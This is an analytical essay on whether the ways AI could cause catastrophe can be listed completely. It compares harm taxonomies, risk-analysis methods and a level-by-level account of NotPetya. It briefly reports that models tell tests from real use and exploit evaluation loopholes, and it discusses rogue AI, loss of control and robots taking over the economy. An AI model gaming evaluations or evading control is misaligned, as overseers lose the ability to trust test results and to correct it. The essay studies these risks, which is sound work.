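# Harm categories and attack plans: at what level can the ways AI could cause catastrophe be listed?

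## Why it matters whether the ways AI could cause catastrophe can be listed

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause, or help people cause, harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) applies the term to events with devastating consequences for very large numbers of people, and calls a catastrophe existential if humanity could not recover from it. Extinction is the clearest example, but a permanent dystopia would also count.

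Researchers have warned for years that AI could cause catastrophe. The general press began to cover these warnings seriously in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI developer Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several outlets responded by listing ways this could happen. Whether any such list can be complete matters in practice because developers and governments already test for AI dangers, and guard against them, one listed item at a time.

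### Actors, tests and frameworks

A threat actor is the party that carries out a harmful act. The two kinds of threat actor with AI are people who misuse an AI system and AI systems that act without or against human instructions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a news explainer from September 2026, describes the same two kinds of threat as humans weaponizing AI and humans losing control of it.

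These categories can overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as misuse when a person deliberately releases an uncontrolled AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision), even though the system carries on the harm that the person starts. A milder mixture has already occurred. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* describes an attacker who used two commercial AI systems against nine Mexican government agencies and compromised some 400 million records. The attacker set the tasks and left the systems to work out the steps.

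Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the scale of the attack, that comes from using AI. Measuring it requires a baseline of what the attacker could do without AI. For example, if one group in fifty would succeed at an attack with textbooks and a search engine, and three in fifty would succeed if they also had an AI system, the uplift is two in fifty (the numbers are only illustrative). A system that repeats what any library holds gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming. The concept fits human attackers best, because when an AI system acts on its own there is no unaided attacker to compare it with. In that case, the question is whether the system can carry out the attack at all.

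A capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something dangerous or help a person do it. The results are often inconclusive. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that drew on more than 100 experts, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies added these safeguards even though the tests had not shown that the models would provide such help.

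A company's frontier safety framework sets out how it responds to such a result. These published rules cover which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards it applies if a model has them. ("Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day.) Developers began to publish these frameworks in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, and they are often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers.

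Every such framework has to start from a list. A company cannot test for a capability that nobody there has thought to write down.

### What depends on the list

Suppose that a developer lists five routes to catastrophe and shows, by testing and by safeguards, that the chance of catastrophe by each is at most one in a thousand. The chance that at least one of the five occurs is then at most the sum, one in two hundred. In general, for *n* listed routes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

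P(catastrophe) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ + r,

where r is the probability of catastrophe by some route missing from the list. Tests of the listed routes bear on the p terms. If the list is complete, r is zero, and a clean set of results puts a limit on the whole danger. If the list is incomplete, the same clean results leave an unknown remainder: 0.005 + r might be 0.006 or it might be 0.3.

A model that tests show is too weak for any of the five listed routes is probably too weak for many unlisted ones, so the tests also provide some evidence about the risk from unlisted routes. How much evidence depends on how closely the unlisted routes resemble the listed ones, which is hard to judge for routes that nobody has described.

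The number of ways AI could cause catastrophe also affects how a government can defend against them. It can defend against each one if there are only a few, but if there are very many, it must either choose among them or look for something that many of them have in common and guard that.

Even a complete list would not be enough to make clean test results trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This makes the estimates of the p terms less reliable. Better tests of the listed routes would do little to solve the separate problem of routes missing from the list.

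People who disagree about whether to worry about AI at all also draw opposite lessons from the lack of specifics. The Associated Press story *How AI could put humanity at risk* (Ortutay and Chan, Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Coxon conceding that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". In the same story, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismisses the doomsday arguments as science fiction. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, says he is annoyed by a common reply to such doubts, which is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence (an AI more capable than humans) would do, any more than a family dog can imagine thermonuclear war. If the reply is right, humans could not draw up a complete list of concrete plans, but a complete list of some other kind might still be possible.

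### How published lists divide the ground

Several of the works already mentioned list dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their list in 2023 for a wide audience. Eisenpress wrote *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (2024), a web page for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The table compares these two lists with three press lists from 2026 and the headings used by Bengio and colleagues. Its last column applies the same test case to all six, in which an AI system, acting on its own, creates and releases a dangerous pathogen.

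| List | Headings | Where the test case would fall |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | malicious use; AI race; organizational risks; rogue AIs | rogue AIs, although bioterrorism stands under malicious use |
| Eisenpress | bad actors; systemic risks; rogue AI | rogue AI, although bioweapons stand under bad actors |
| Bengio and colleagues | malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks | malfunctions (loss of control), although biological risks stand under malicious use |
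| Los Angeles Times | nuclear winter; bioweapons; runaway AI; AI internet takeover | bioweapons or runaway AI |
| CNA | "we'll never know"; paperclips; bioweapons; nuclear war; other humans | bioweapons |
| The Straits Times | bioterrorism; cyberattacks; weapons and warfare; influence campaigns | bioterrorism, if there can be terrorism without a terrorist |

Hendrycks and colleagues sort the risks under four headings by cause: intentional (malicious use), structural (the race between companies or states), accidental (failures inside organizations) and internal to the AI system (rogue AIs). A biological weapon is therefore an example under a heading, not a heading. They caution that their examples of malicious use are "only those we can foresee", and that AI might help create dangerous technology that nobody can presently imagine. Eisenpress's caveat covers the whole page, which is "not a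 comprehensive list of all risks, or even the most likely risks".

Even when two lists share a heading, their contents can differ. Eisenpress uses "systemic risks" for dangers that arise as AI becomes part of complex systems, such as the command and control of nuclear weapons, or an economy and politics that gradually escape human control. Bengio and colleagues use the term for effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. The two meanings overlap only in the gradual loss of human control.

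The Associated Press list in the Los Angeles Times follows no single principle. Nuclear winter is a result, bioweapons are a means, runaway AI is a kind of threat actor and an internet takeover is an event. One chain of events could easily fall under two or three of these. The entries also differ in severity. Ortutay and Chan say that attacks like an internet takeover might not end humanity, though they could kill people. The Straits Times list is more uniform, since all four headings name means of harm. But it has no heading for the runaway agents in its title, and nearly all its cases involve people misusing AI.

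Walsh says he ordered his five scenarios roughly from most vague to most precise, and argues that the order also runs from least to most probable. The ordering by precision is open to doubt, because his last entry, "other humans", covers job losses, misinformation, fractured politics and artificial companionship, which is hardly more precise than a released virus. His first entry, "We'll never know", differs from the rest because it describes no particular danger and could include anything the other four leave out.

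### The MIT AI Risk Repository

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) systematically collects such lists. It draws on 74 documents that classify the risks of AI, found through database searches and expert suggestions, and copies each category and subcategory in its original wording. The current database has 1,725 entries. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version, of August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 documents, and the fourth, of December 2025, had more than 1,700.

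The figure of 1,725 counts entries, not separate ways AI could do harm, let alone cause catastrophe. A broad category and its subdivisions each get an entry, so "Privacy risks" can appear alongside "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information". Two documents that name the same danger produce two entries. At one point Slattery and colleagues call the 1,725 risks distinct, but their method of collection does not support this, and it fits poorly with their own remark that the source documents partly overlap. Many entries also describe harms that are serious but not catastrophic, such as fraud or unequal treatment.

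Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries in two ways. The first scheme records who or what causes the risk, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it comes before or after the system's release, with an "other" option under each. The second groups risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domains overlap, so weapons development, for example, appears both in a subdomain on malicious actors and in one on AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The coders assigned each entry to the place that fitted best. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether independent users would sort the entries in the same way.

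As a rough comparison, the 74 documents covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains. The narrowest covered one and the broadest covered 20, so even the documents meant to map the whole field left some out. Only 7% of the documents covered risks from many AI systems interacting with one another.

Slattery and colleagues began by sorting their entries into six areas of risk from a 2022 classification for language models, which they judged to be among the most comprehensive available. Many entries did not fit, most commonly those about failures of AI safety, attacks on AI systems, and competition or weak governance. The team revised the headings and sorted again until all the relevant entries had a place. Some 13% of the entries remained unclassified because they lacked the necessary detail or did not describe a risk. The database more than doubled in sixteen months and still fits under seven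 headings.

### Five ways or endless ways

Two common claims about how AI could cause catastrophe seem to contradict each other. One is that there are only about five ways, for example biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks, and persuasion. The other is that there are endless ways.

Both claims can be true, because the people who make them are counting different things. Someone who says five is counting broad kinds of harm, while someone who says endless is counting concrete plans, each with its own people, target, means and timing. Similarly, there are only a few ways to get from London to Paris (by air, by rail, or by road and sea) but endless possible itineraries. There are also levels of detail between a kind of harm and a finished plan, such as a short scenario or a bare sequence of steps, and a list that is complete at one level may be far from complete at the next.

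## Five levels at which a route to catastrophe can be described

People describe routes from AI to catastrophe at five main levels of detail. Each level adds something to the one above it.

| Level | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | how much harm results, and to whom | how the harm comes about |
| Harm category | a broad kind of harm or means of harm, such as biological or cyber | who acts, against whom, and why |
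| Threat scenario | who does what to whom, with what result | the steps |
| Attack chain | the steps that the scenario needs, in order | how anyone carries out a step |
| Attack plan | the people, target, means and timing for every step | nothing that the attacker can settle beforehand |

Each detail added to a description reduces the number of possible events that fit it. "A million people die" fits a great many events. "A million people die in a biological attack" fits fewer, and "an extremist group starts an epidemic in a rival country and a million people die" fits fewer still. An attack chain would add that the group has to obtain a pathogen before it can release one. A plan would name the group's members, the city and the day, and would fit hardly more than one event.

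Security specialists sometimes divide these levels differently. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *threat scenario* as a set of threat events "partially ordered in time", so that some have to come before others. It defines a *threat event* as anything with the potential for undesirable consequences. NIST's threat scenario is therefore closer to an attack chain than to a threat scenario as the table uses the term.

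Threat scenarios can also be coarser or finer. Dwivedi (2024), in *A Multidimensional Cyber Threat Scenario Enumeration Model for Resilience Engineering*, wanted a list that engineers could work through while designing a system to withstand cyberattacks. There were too many complete sequences of hostile actions to consider one by one, so Dwivedi described each scenario by six broad features, such as how the attacker gains access and whether the attack exposes data, corrupts it or makes it unavailable. Five of the features have three possible values and one has five, which gives at most 3⁵ × 5 = 1,215 scenarios, not all of which matter for a given system. Dwivedi usually includes a feature because its values call for different defences. For example, guarding a network connection takes quite different measures from vetting a supplier. This is a sensible rule for how much detail a scenario needs,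 because it leaves out distinctions that wouldn't change anyone's response.

Someone who chose other features would get another list. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, point out that different methods of finding scenarios can produce different sets for the same problem. They think this does no practical harm, but it is awkward for a definition of risk that includes the set of scenarios. They therefore treat any such set as an approximation to a "true" set that belongs to the problem itself. The figure of 1,215 likewise depends on Dwivedi's choice of six features and is not the number of ways to attack a computer system.

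Cybersecurity also has an established distinction like the one between a chain and a plan. Portland State University's *Adversary Models*, a course page, distinguishes "kill chains", which give the stages of an intrusion from first contact to completion, from catalogues of the specific actions attackers take at each stage. The best-known catalogue, ATT&CK, is maintained by the nonprofit MITRE and sorts behaviour into tactics (an attacker's immediate goals), techniques (the means of reaching them) and procedures (the particular ways attackers have used a technique). Tactics resemble the steps of an attack chain, while procedures belong in an attack plan. MITRE expects tactics to stay fairly stable because attackers' goals rarely change, but says it is difficult to know all the procedures in advance.

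### NotPetya at each level

NotPetya was malicious software that spread around the world in June 2017. Investigators and economists have documented it well enough to describe it at every level, although it did not involve AI or cause a catastrophe.

**Outcome.** NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage, according to a White House assessment cited in the Columbia University case study *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). The shipping company Maersk, which had nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, lost the use of 17 of its 76 ports. A Pennsylvania hospital group lost critical computer systems for about a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. Radiation monitoring at the Chernobyl nuclear plant went offline, according to Minárik's *NotPetya (2017)*.

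Even the total cost of NotPetya depends on what one counts. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected hackers launch NotPetya malware attack* puts the global cost at $1.2 billion. The Council on Foreign Relations gave the same figure in an early review, but only for companies that had reported losses, and it expected the real cost to be much higher. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023), in *Pirates without borders*, found that the damage spread from the firms directly hit to their customers, and that this amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold.

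**Harm category.** NotPetya was a cyberattack. That puts it under the same heading as the theft of a single password.

**Threat scenario.** A state's military intelligence service uses malicious software to disrupt a neighbouring country's economy, and makes the attack look like an ordinary criminal's demand for ransom. This follows the British government's account of NotPetya in *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, which names Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors as the main targets. Russia denies responsibility. The ransom demand looks like a disguise because it had brought in only about $10,000 by 4 July, according to Minárik, and the victims could never have recovered their data.

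**Attack chain.** The attackers compromise a supplier whose software the targets trust, then use the supplier to reach its customers. The malicious software spreads through each customer's internal network and makes the data there unusable. This chain would fit another country and supplier equally well, and it doesn't show how to carry out any of the steps.

**Attack plan.** The supplier was Intellect Service, a Ukrainian firm whose tax software about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used, according to Steinberg and colleagues. The attack came on 27 June 2017, the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day. US prosecutors have charged officers of Unit 74455 of Russian military intelligence with the attack, and the indictment specifies which officers allegedly developed which components of NotPetya. Judging by the press release, which describes the charges as "merely accusations", none of the officers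 has been convicted.

The attack probably spread further than planned, but accounts disagree about how much further. The New York Federal Reserve blog post *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (Liberty Street Economics, 2021) describes the spread beyond the original target as inadvertent. Minárik likewise believes that the attackers meant the software to stay within internal networks, and that it spread abroad because multinational companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to their networks elsewhere. The UK Foreign Office attributes the spread to the software's indiscriminate design. Steinberg and colleagues think that Russia also wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine, in which case Maersk's losses were partly intended. It is harder to believe that anyone intended to infect Rosneft and Gazprom, two large Russian state companies. The security company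 ESET estimated that some 80% of the damage fell in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018).

Whether NotPetya was unprecedented also depends on the level at which it is described. Cyberattacks were common by 2017, and according to the indictment the same group had already attacked Ukraine's power grid, finance ministry and treasury. An attack through this tax software on the eve of this holiday was new, but any attack is new if its description includes the date. In discussing which threats to treat as urgent, the Shostack + Friends Blog, written by a security practitioner, also points out that whether an attack "has not happened" depends on the level of abstraction.

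### Capabilities, actors and severity

Harm categories are easily confused with capabilities, which are things an AI system can do. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classes a model's biological capabilities as a hazard (a potential source of harm) because they can serve medical research as well as weapons. On a company's list of capabilities to test, "biological" refers to what its model can do, but on a list of harms it refers to something that could happen in the world, with or without the model. A single capability can also contribute to harms in several categories. For example, an AI system that plans long projects well could help with nearly any kind of attack.

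A category also does not identify the threat actor. Chin assigns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks to human actors, but leaves the actor open for cyberattacks, since AI systems could in theory carry these out without human involvement. Yet in Chin's own example of a sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI creates biological weapons. That event belongs under both "loss of control", which describes who is acting, and "biological", which describes the means. This is why an AI that releases a pathogen on its own was so hard to place in the published lists.

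Finally, a harm category has no minimum severity. Chin's example of a catastrophic harm is several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. In 2001 someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail, killing five people and infecting 17 more. Chin describes this as one of the worst biological attacks in history, but its death toll was lower than the several million in Chin's example by a factor of several hundred thousand. Every harm category contains many small events and a few possible enormous ones, so a severity threshold includes only some of the events in each.

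### The usual five entries are of different kinds

The most familiar short list of routes is biological, chemical, nuclear, cyber and persuasion. The first three name what does the damage, namely a pathogen, a poison, or a nuclear explosion and its radiation. Cyber and persuasion name ways of gaining access to something or getting other people to act, so knowing that an attack is a cyberattack doesn't tell you what will hurt the victims. Chin similarly calls the pathway from a cyberattack to harm less direct, because the harm depends on the target. A cyberattack might cut off electricity, interrupt trade or start a conflict between states.

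Persuasion is even further from the damage, because the persuaded person still has to act. For example, an AI system might persuade an official to start a war, in which weapons then kill the victims.

Persuasion is therefore both an entry on the list and a step in plans that people file under the other entries. The US indictment describes several spearphishing campaigns, in which attackers send deceptive messages to chosen people to trick them into giving access. The targets included the French president's political party and officials at the 2018 Winter Olympics. People usually classify these campaigns as cyberattacks, although each relied on fooling somebody. Another campaign combined persuasion with hacking to target organizations investigating a chemical attack, the poisoning of Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent. Someone planning a biological attack might also use persuasion, for example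 to recruit helpers.

A list sorted only by what does the damage would drop cyber and persuasion, and would need entries such as the loss of electricity, food or government instead. A list sorted only by ways in would drop the biological, chemical and nuclear entries. The mixed list is still useful for dividing work among specialists, since experts on pathogens and experts on computer networks need different training and run different tests. It is less useful for counting, because "five ways" suggests five separate routes, when many plans would use two or three of the five.

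The sum of the probabilities is still a valid upper limit when categories overlap, because counting a catastrophe under two headings only raises the sum. But the overlap can mislead anyone who reads the separate figures as shares of the danger. A low figure for persuasion might only mean that whoever made the estimate counted most of the plans that use persuasion under cyber.

### Hard cases

Suppose an intruder takes over the computers that run a chemical plant and makes it release a toxic gas. The category is cyber if the attack is classified by how the intruder got in, and chemical if it is classified by what injures people. Both labels are correct, because a harm category can be either a kind of harm or a means of harm, so a list-maker who wants only one label needs a rule for choosing. This problem disappears at the next level down. There is one threat scenario, in which an intruder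 causes a gas release, and one attack chain, in which the intrusion comes before the release. Physical damage by computer is plausible, since the Stuxnet software reportedly damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, as Chin recounts, and the US indictment attributes blackouts in Ukraine to malicious software.

An accident has a causal path but no plan, because nobody is trying to bring about the result. Chin avoids the common term "threat modeling" because it implies a threat actor. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, for example, stock indices fell and recovered in less than half an hour, and nearly $1 trillion of market value disappeared in the process. An investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission traced the crash to one very large sell order and to the automated trading programs that sold in response. The event has an outcome, an ordered series of steps,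 and exact particulars, down to the minute, but these do not make up an attack plan because nobody chose them in order to crash the market. For accidents, the fourth level is a chain of events rather than an attack chain, and the fifth level is a full record of what happened, which nobody has until afterwards.

Slow harm from many interacting systems fits the levels least well. In Chin's scenario for gradual loss of control, AI systems take over more and more work, people can no longer earn a living, and humans lose their autonomy. The outcome and category are clear enough, but the threat scenario is harder to state, because "who does what to whom" has no good answer when thousands of firms each make a reasonable decision to automate. An ordered chain is also an approximation, since the effects feed back into their causes. Chin lists "AI displaces human labour" as the event, but this would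 be a change lasting years. For environmental harm from data centres, Chin concedes that no single event triggers the harm. Someone who searched for an attack in such cases would find none and might wrongly conclude that there was no danger.

### Dimensions and pathways

Chin's paper is useful here because it describes each risk in two separate ways. It covers six risks: CBRN, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. First, Chin gives each of them a profile along seven dimensions:

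- **intent:** whether anyone means to cause the harm;
- **competency:** whether the harm comes from an AI system succeeding at something or failing at it;
- **entity:** whether humans, AI systems or both act;
- **polarity:** whether one agent or several are involved;
- **linearity:** whether causes lead to effects in a straight line or through feedback and cascades;
- **reach:** whether the effects stay with those directly involved or spill over to others;
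- **order:** whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of some earlier effect.

The dimensions have no order in time, so a profile contains no steps. It can be used to find protective measures that suit a whole class of risks. For example, Chin recommends that companies check who their customers are to address intentional harm, and recommends mapping how agents interact to address harm involving several agents. Two risks can have the same profile but reach harm by very different routes, as Chin says of CBRN weapons and nanoweapons (weapons built at a microscopic scale).

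Second, Chin traces a pathway for each risk from a hazard through an event to a consequence, and draws an example as a flowchart. The biological example starts with the release of an AI tool for biological design. A malicious actor uses it to help design, produce and release a biological agent, and a pandemic may follow. Compared with the word "biological" alone, this adds an actor, an order of events and a role for the AI. It also shows where someone could intervene. Developers can limit what the tool can do before anyone misuses it, and governments can prepare to contain an outbreak. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that is good at many kinds of work. Most people want such AI, so Chin puts most of the protective measures later in the pathway, in how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

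Some of the profiles are doubtful. Chin gives CBRN and cyber risks an "internalized" reach, meaning that the consequences mostly stay with those directly involved. But a pandemic would harm many other people, and NotPetya caused losses for customers of the firms it hit. Chin rates the competency for gradual loss of control as "variable" in the main discussion but "competent" in the summary. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective and that the six risks are not exhaustive.

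Chin also states a narrower limitation, which is that each pathway shows a single scenario for its risk, with no probabilities. Among the five levels, the pathways lie between a threat scenario and an attack chain, because they put events in order but include only a few broad steps. One pathway can show that a category contains at least one intelligible route to harm, but not how many others it contains or whether a measure that blocks this route would block them.

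For sudden loss of control, Chin had to take the steps from a work of fiction. According to Chin, people who argue for this risk usually present catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence, without spelling out the physical steps. They name an actor and an outcome but say almost nothing about the levels in between.

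## How a list of harm categories can be made complete

A list of harm categories is complete if every possible case falls under at least one entry. Someone might believe a list is complete because of how its entries divide up the possibilities, because every case so far has fitted, or because of an argument that nothing else could work. Each of these reasons would have to be refuted in a different way.

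### Definition, experience and theory

"Biological or not biological" covers every possible catastrophe by definition. So does any list with an "other" category for whatever the named categories miss, which makes "biological and other" as complete as "biological, chemical, nuclear, cyber, persuasion and other". No event could refute these lists, because they rule nothing out. A list-maker can still leave a gap between two headings by mistake, but a careful reader can find it from the wording alone.

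A list is complete by experience when every case that anyone has met so far fits it, so a single case that doesn't fit is enough to refute a claim of this kind. In early 1894 chemists could have made such a claim about the groups of the periodic table. Later that year Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay announced argon, which belonged to none of the groups, and chemists eventually gave it and its relatives a new column.

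New entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository have kept fitting under its seven domains, which is some evidence that the domains are complete. But those entries are dangers that somebody wrote about, and no AI catastrophe has happened yet. The fit mostly shows that newer authors worry about the same broad subjects as earlier ones. A danger that no author has thought of cannot appear in the database, so it cannot show that a domain is missing.

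A list is complete by theory when there is an argument that nothing outside it could cause a catastrophe. One such argument is that physics allows only a few ways of killing billions of people, all already on the list. A critic could refute this argument by showing that a premise is false or by finding a way of killing billions that it rules out. Unlike experience, a good theory can cover cases that nobody has seen, but only within its subject. An argument about ways of killing would not cover the permanent dystopia that Hendrycks and colleagues also count as an existential catastrophe.

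The claim that a list of harm categories is complete can shift from being based on experience to being true by definition, even if the wording of the list stays the same. Suppose someone claims from experience that every AI catastrophe will be biological, chemical, nuclear, cyber or a matter of persuasion, and a critic describes an AI system that uses factory robots to build ordinary guns. The defender could reply that this counts as cyber because the AI system runs on computers. But by that reasoning every AI catastrophe is a cyber catastrophe, so the list is complete only because of how "cyber" is defined, and it no longer predicts anything.

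### The omnicide taxonomy

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, offer a list that openly relies on definition. They define omnicide as an event that kills all or almost all humans. They wrote for people who hear that AI could cause human extinction and ask "But how?"

Critch and Tsimerman first ask whether the omnicide resulted from an intent to kill. If not, it is unintentional. If so, they ask whether a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system had that intent. This gives five categories, which they call exhaustive. Some events fit more than one, for example if a state and a company both set out to kill. Critch and Tsimerman suggest putting such an event in the first category that fits, so that no event appears twice.

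The division into intentional and unintentional is certainly exhaustive, but the division of intent into four kinds is less obviously so. For example, millions of people with no common organization might turn on one another after years of AI-made propaganda. No state or institution would have intended these killings, and Critch and Tsimerman describe their "individuals" case as a relatively small group of people. The list covers the event only if "individuals" means any humans who are not acting as a state or an institution. The five categories are then exhaustive, because "individuals" is a residual category for human intent.

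Critch and Tsimerman also need a rule for killings that spread. Following the legal doctrine of transferred intent, they count an omnicide as intentional if somebody intends to kill some people and almost everyone dies as a result. Some cases still need a judgement. In their example of unintentional omnicide, robots take over the economy and then politics, solar panels and other infrastructure for machines replace farmland, and most people starve. Along the way the machines kill some humans who protest violently, so there was an intent to kill somebody. Critch and Tsimerman evidently regard the starvation as the cause of the omnicide and these killings as incidental. That seems right, but a reader who disagreed would only move the event to another category, and the list would still be complete.

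They call it a tautology that human survival requires preventing all five kinds of omnicide. Preventing them would not be sufficient, because the five kinds leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, which involves no killing. Whether a list is complete depends on which cases it is supposed to cover, and a complete list of omnicides does not cover every kind of extinction.

The five categories also don't specify how the harm would be done. In the example for institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases lethal pathogens, but a state, an individual or an AI system could use pathogens too. The categories wouldn't help someone decide whether to protect laboratories or power stations. The answer to "But how?" comes from the example scenarios that Critch and Tsimerman wrote for the categories. Each of these, like Chin's pathways, is only one of many that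 would fit its category.

### Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear reactors have argued about completeness since the 1970s. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the definition of risk that many of them use. A risk analysis has to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. One set of answers is a triplet (s, p, x), in which s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage it would do. Kaplan and Garrick define the risk as the set of all the triplets:

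R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}.

They object to the common formula "probability times consequence", which turns each triplet into a single number. Under that formula, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths counts as the same risk as one certain death.

Kaplan and Garrick point out that each "scenario" in such a list is a category of scenarios. "Pipe break", for instance, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. A finite list can therefore cover infinitely many possibilities, but a whole category could still be missing.

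Critics had raised this problem against the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government assessment of accidents at commercial nuclear plants. As Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase them, they worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of, and no amount of careful work on the others would satisfy them. Kaplan and Garrick reply that any alternative to building reactors would need a risk analysis with the same limitation, so incompleteness cannot by itself be an argument against reactors. This is fair if the alternatives are about equally well understood, but it is less convincing when one option is much newer, because people have had less time to find out what can go wrong with it.

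They also add an entry, s_{N+1}, for all scenarios not otherwise on the list, which makes the list "logically complete". They acknowledge that this looks like a logical trick, but argue that it does a little more, because it replaces an emotional question about the unknown with the question of what probability to assign to s_{N+1}. Analysts can then look for evidence as they would for any other probability. They always know that no scenario of this kind has happened yet, because any that had would be on the list under its own name.

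Kaplan and Garrick propose to weigh this evidence with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose that unlisted scenarios happen at an unknown average rate of λ a year. If they happen independently of one another, the probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), so

p(λ, given none in T years) ∝ p(λ) × e^(−λT).

High rates of unlisted accidents quickly become less plausible as years pass without one. Suppose that every rate seemed equally plausible at the start and that reactors have run for 3,000 reactor-years without an unlisted accident. An analyst can then be 95% confident that the rate is below about three divided by the number of reactor-years, or one in a thousand per reactor-year. The same calculation for four years without an AI catastrophe only excludes rates above about three every four years, which is hardly reassuring. The calculation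 also assumes that the years are alike. Kaplan and Garrick pool the records of plants that analysts consider similar, but AI systems change so much from year to year that a catastrophe-free record with one generation gives little evidence about the next.

The "other" category also has a clean record partly because analysts name each unlisted accident after it happens and move it onto the list. This keeps the count for "other" at zero, however often surprises occur. An analyst could estimate how likely surprises are by fixing the list at some date and counting the later events that do not fit it, or by using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Under this method, the probability that the next event will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past events whose kind has occurred only once. If 10 accidents out of 50 were the only ones of their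 kind, there is about a 20% chance that the next accident will be of a new kind. The method needs a record of past events, and none exists for AI catastrophes.

A triplet also needs a consequence as well as a probability, and Kaplan and Garrick explain only how to estimate how often the "other" scenarios happen. We can't tell from a record with no such events whether an unlisted scenario would kill ten people or ten million.

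In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) put a small "c", for "complete", after the brackets in the formula. He meant that the set covers all the possible scenarios, "or at least all the important ones". The qualification makes the claim more realistic, but the claim then depends on the analyst's judgement that any missing scenarios are unlikely or mild, which could be wrong. In Kaplan's later refinement with Haimes, different methods can give different scenario sets for the same problem. This makes the judgement harder to check, because there is no single agreed list to compare against.

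Four decades later, in the conference address *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) still called incompleteness the one criticism of quantitative risk analysis "that stands out over all others". By then he was concerned mainly with what analysts knowingly leave out, rather than with scenarios nobody has thought of. He wanted analysts of nuclear plants to include land contamination, accidents at several reactors at once, failures of roads and power supplies, sabotage, and recovery after an accident. He argued that engineers know how to analyse these things but choose not to because regulations don't require it. An "other" entry doesn't fix this kind of incompleteness, and might make it worse by giving analysts somewhere to put the scenarios they would rather not study.

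Garrick also applied his complaint to threats to all of humanity, and he counted "machine super intelligence" among them. He observed that people have no direct experience of many such risks. Kaplan and Garrick's method for "other" relies on direct experience as evidence.

### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers of science have a similar problem with theories. A scientist who uses Bayes' theorem to compare theories needs probabilities that add up to one, so the list of theories has to be complete. The usual solution is to add the hypothesis that some other theory is true, which Abner Shimony discussed in *Scientific Inference* (1970) as the "catch-all hypothesis". But this hypothesis makes no definite prediction, so it gives no definite probability to the evidence.

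Suppose that theory A has a probability of 0.6 before an experiment, theory B has 0.3, and the catch-all has 0.1. The experiment gives a result that had a probability of 0.2 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true. The updated probabilities also depend on how likely the result was if some unknown theory is true. If that probability was 0.01, A rises to about 0.79 and the catch-all falls below 0.01. If it was 0.9, A falls to 0.5 and the catch-all rises to about 0.38. The catch-all doesn't determine which value is right, because that depends on which unknown theory is true.

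Wesley Salmon's solution, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), was to compare the named theories only with one another. In the example, A ends up four times as probable as B whatever figure the scientist chooses for the catch-all, because that figure cancels out. Similarly, an assessor of AI risk may have good reasons to think a biological catastrophe more likely than a chemical one without any view about "other". But the comparison doesn't give the total probability of catastrophe, which someone needs to decide whether a system is safe enough to release.

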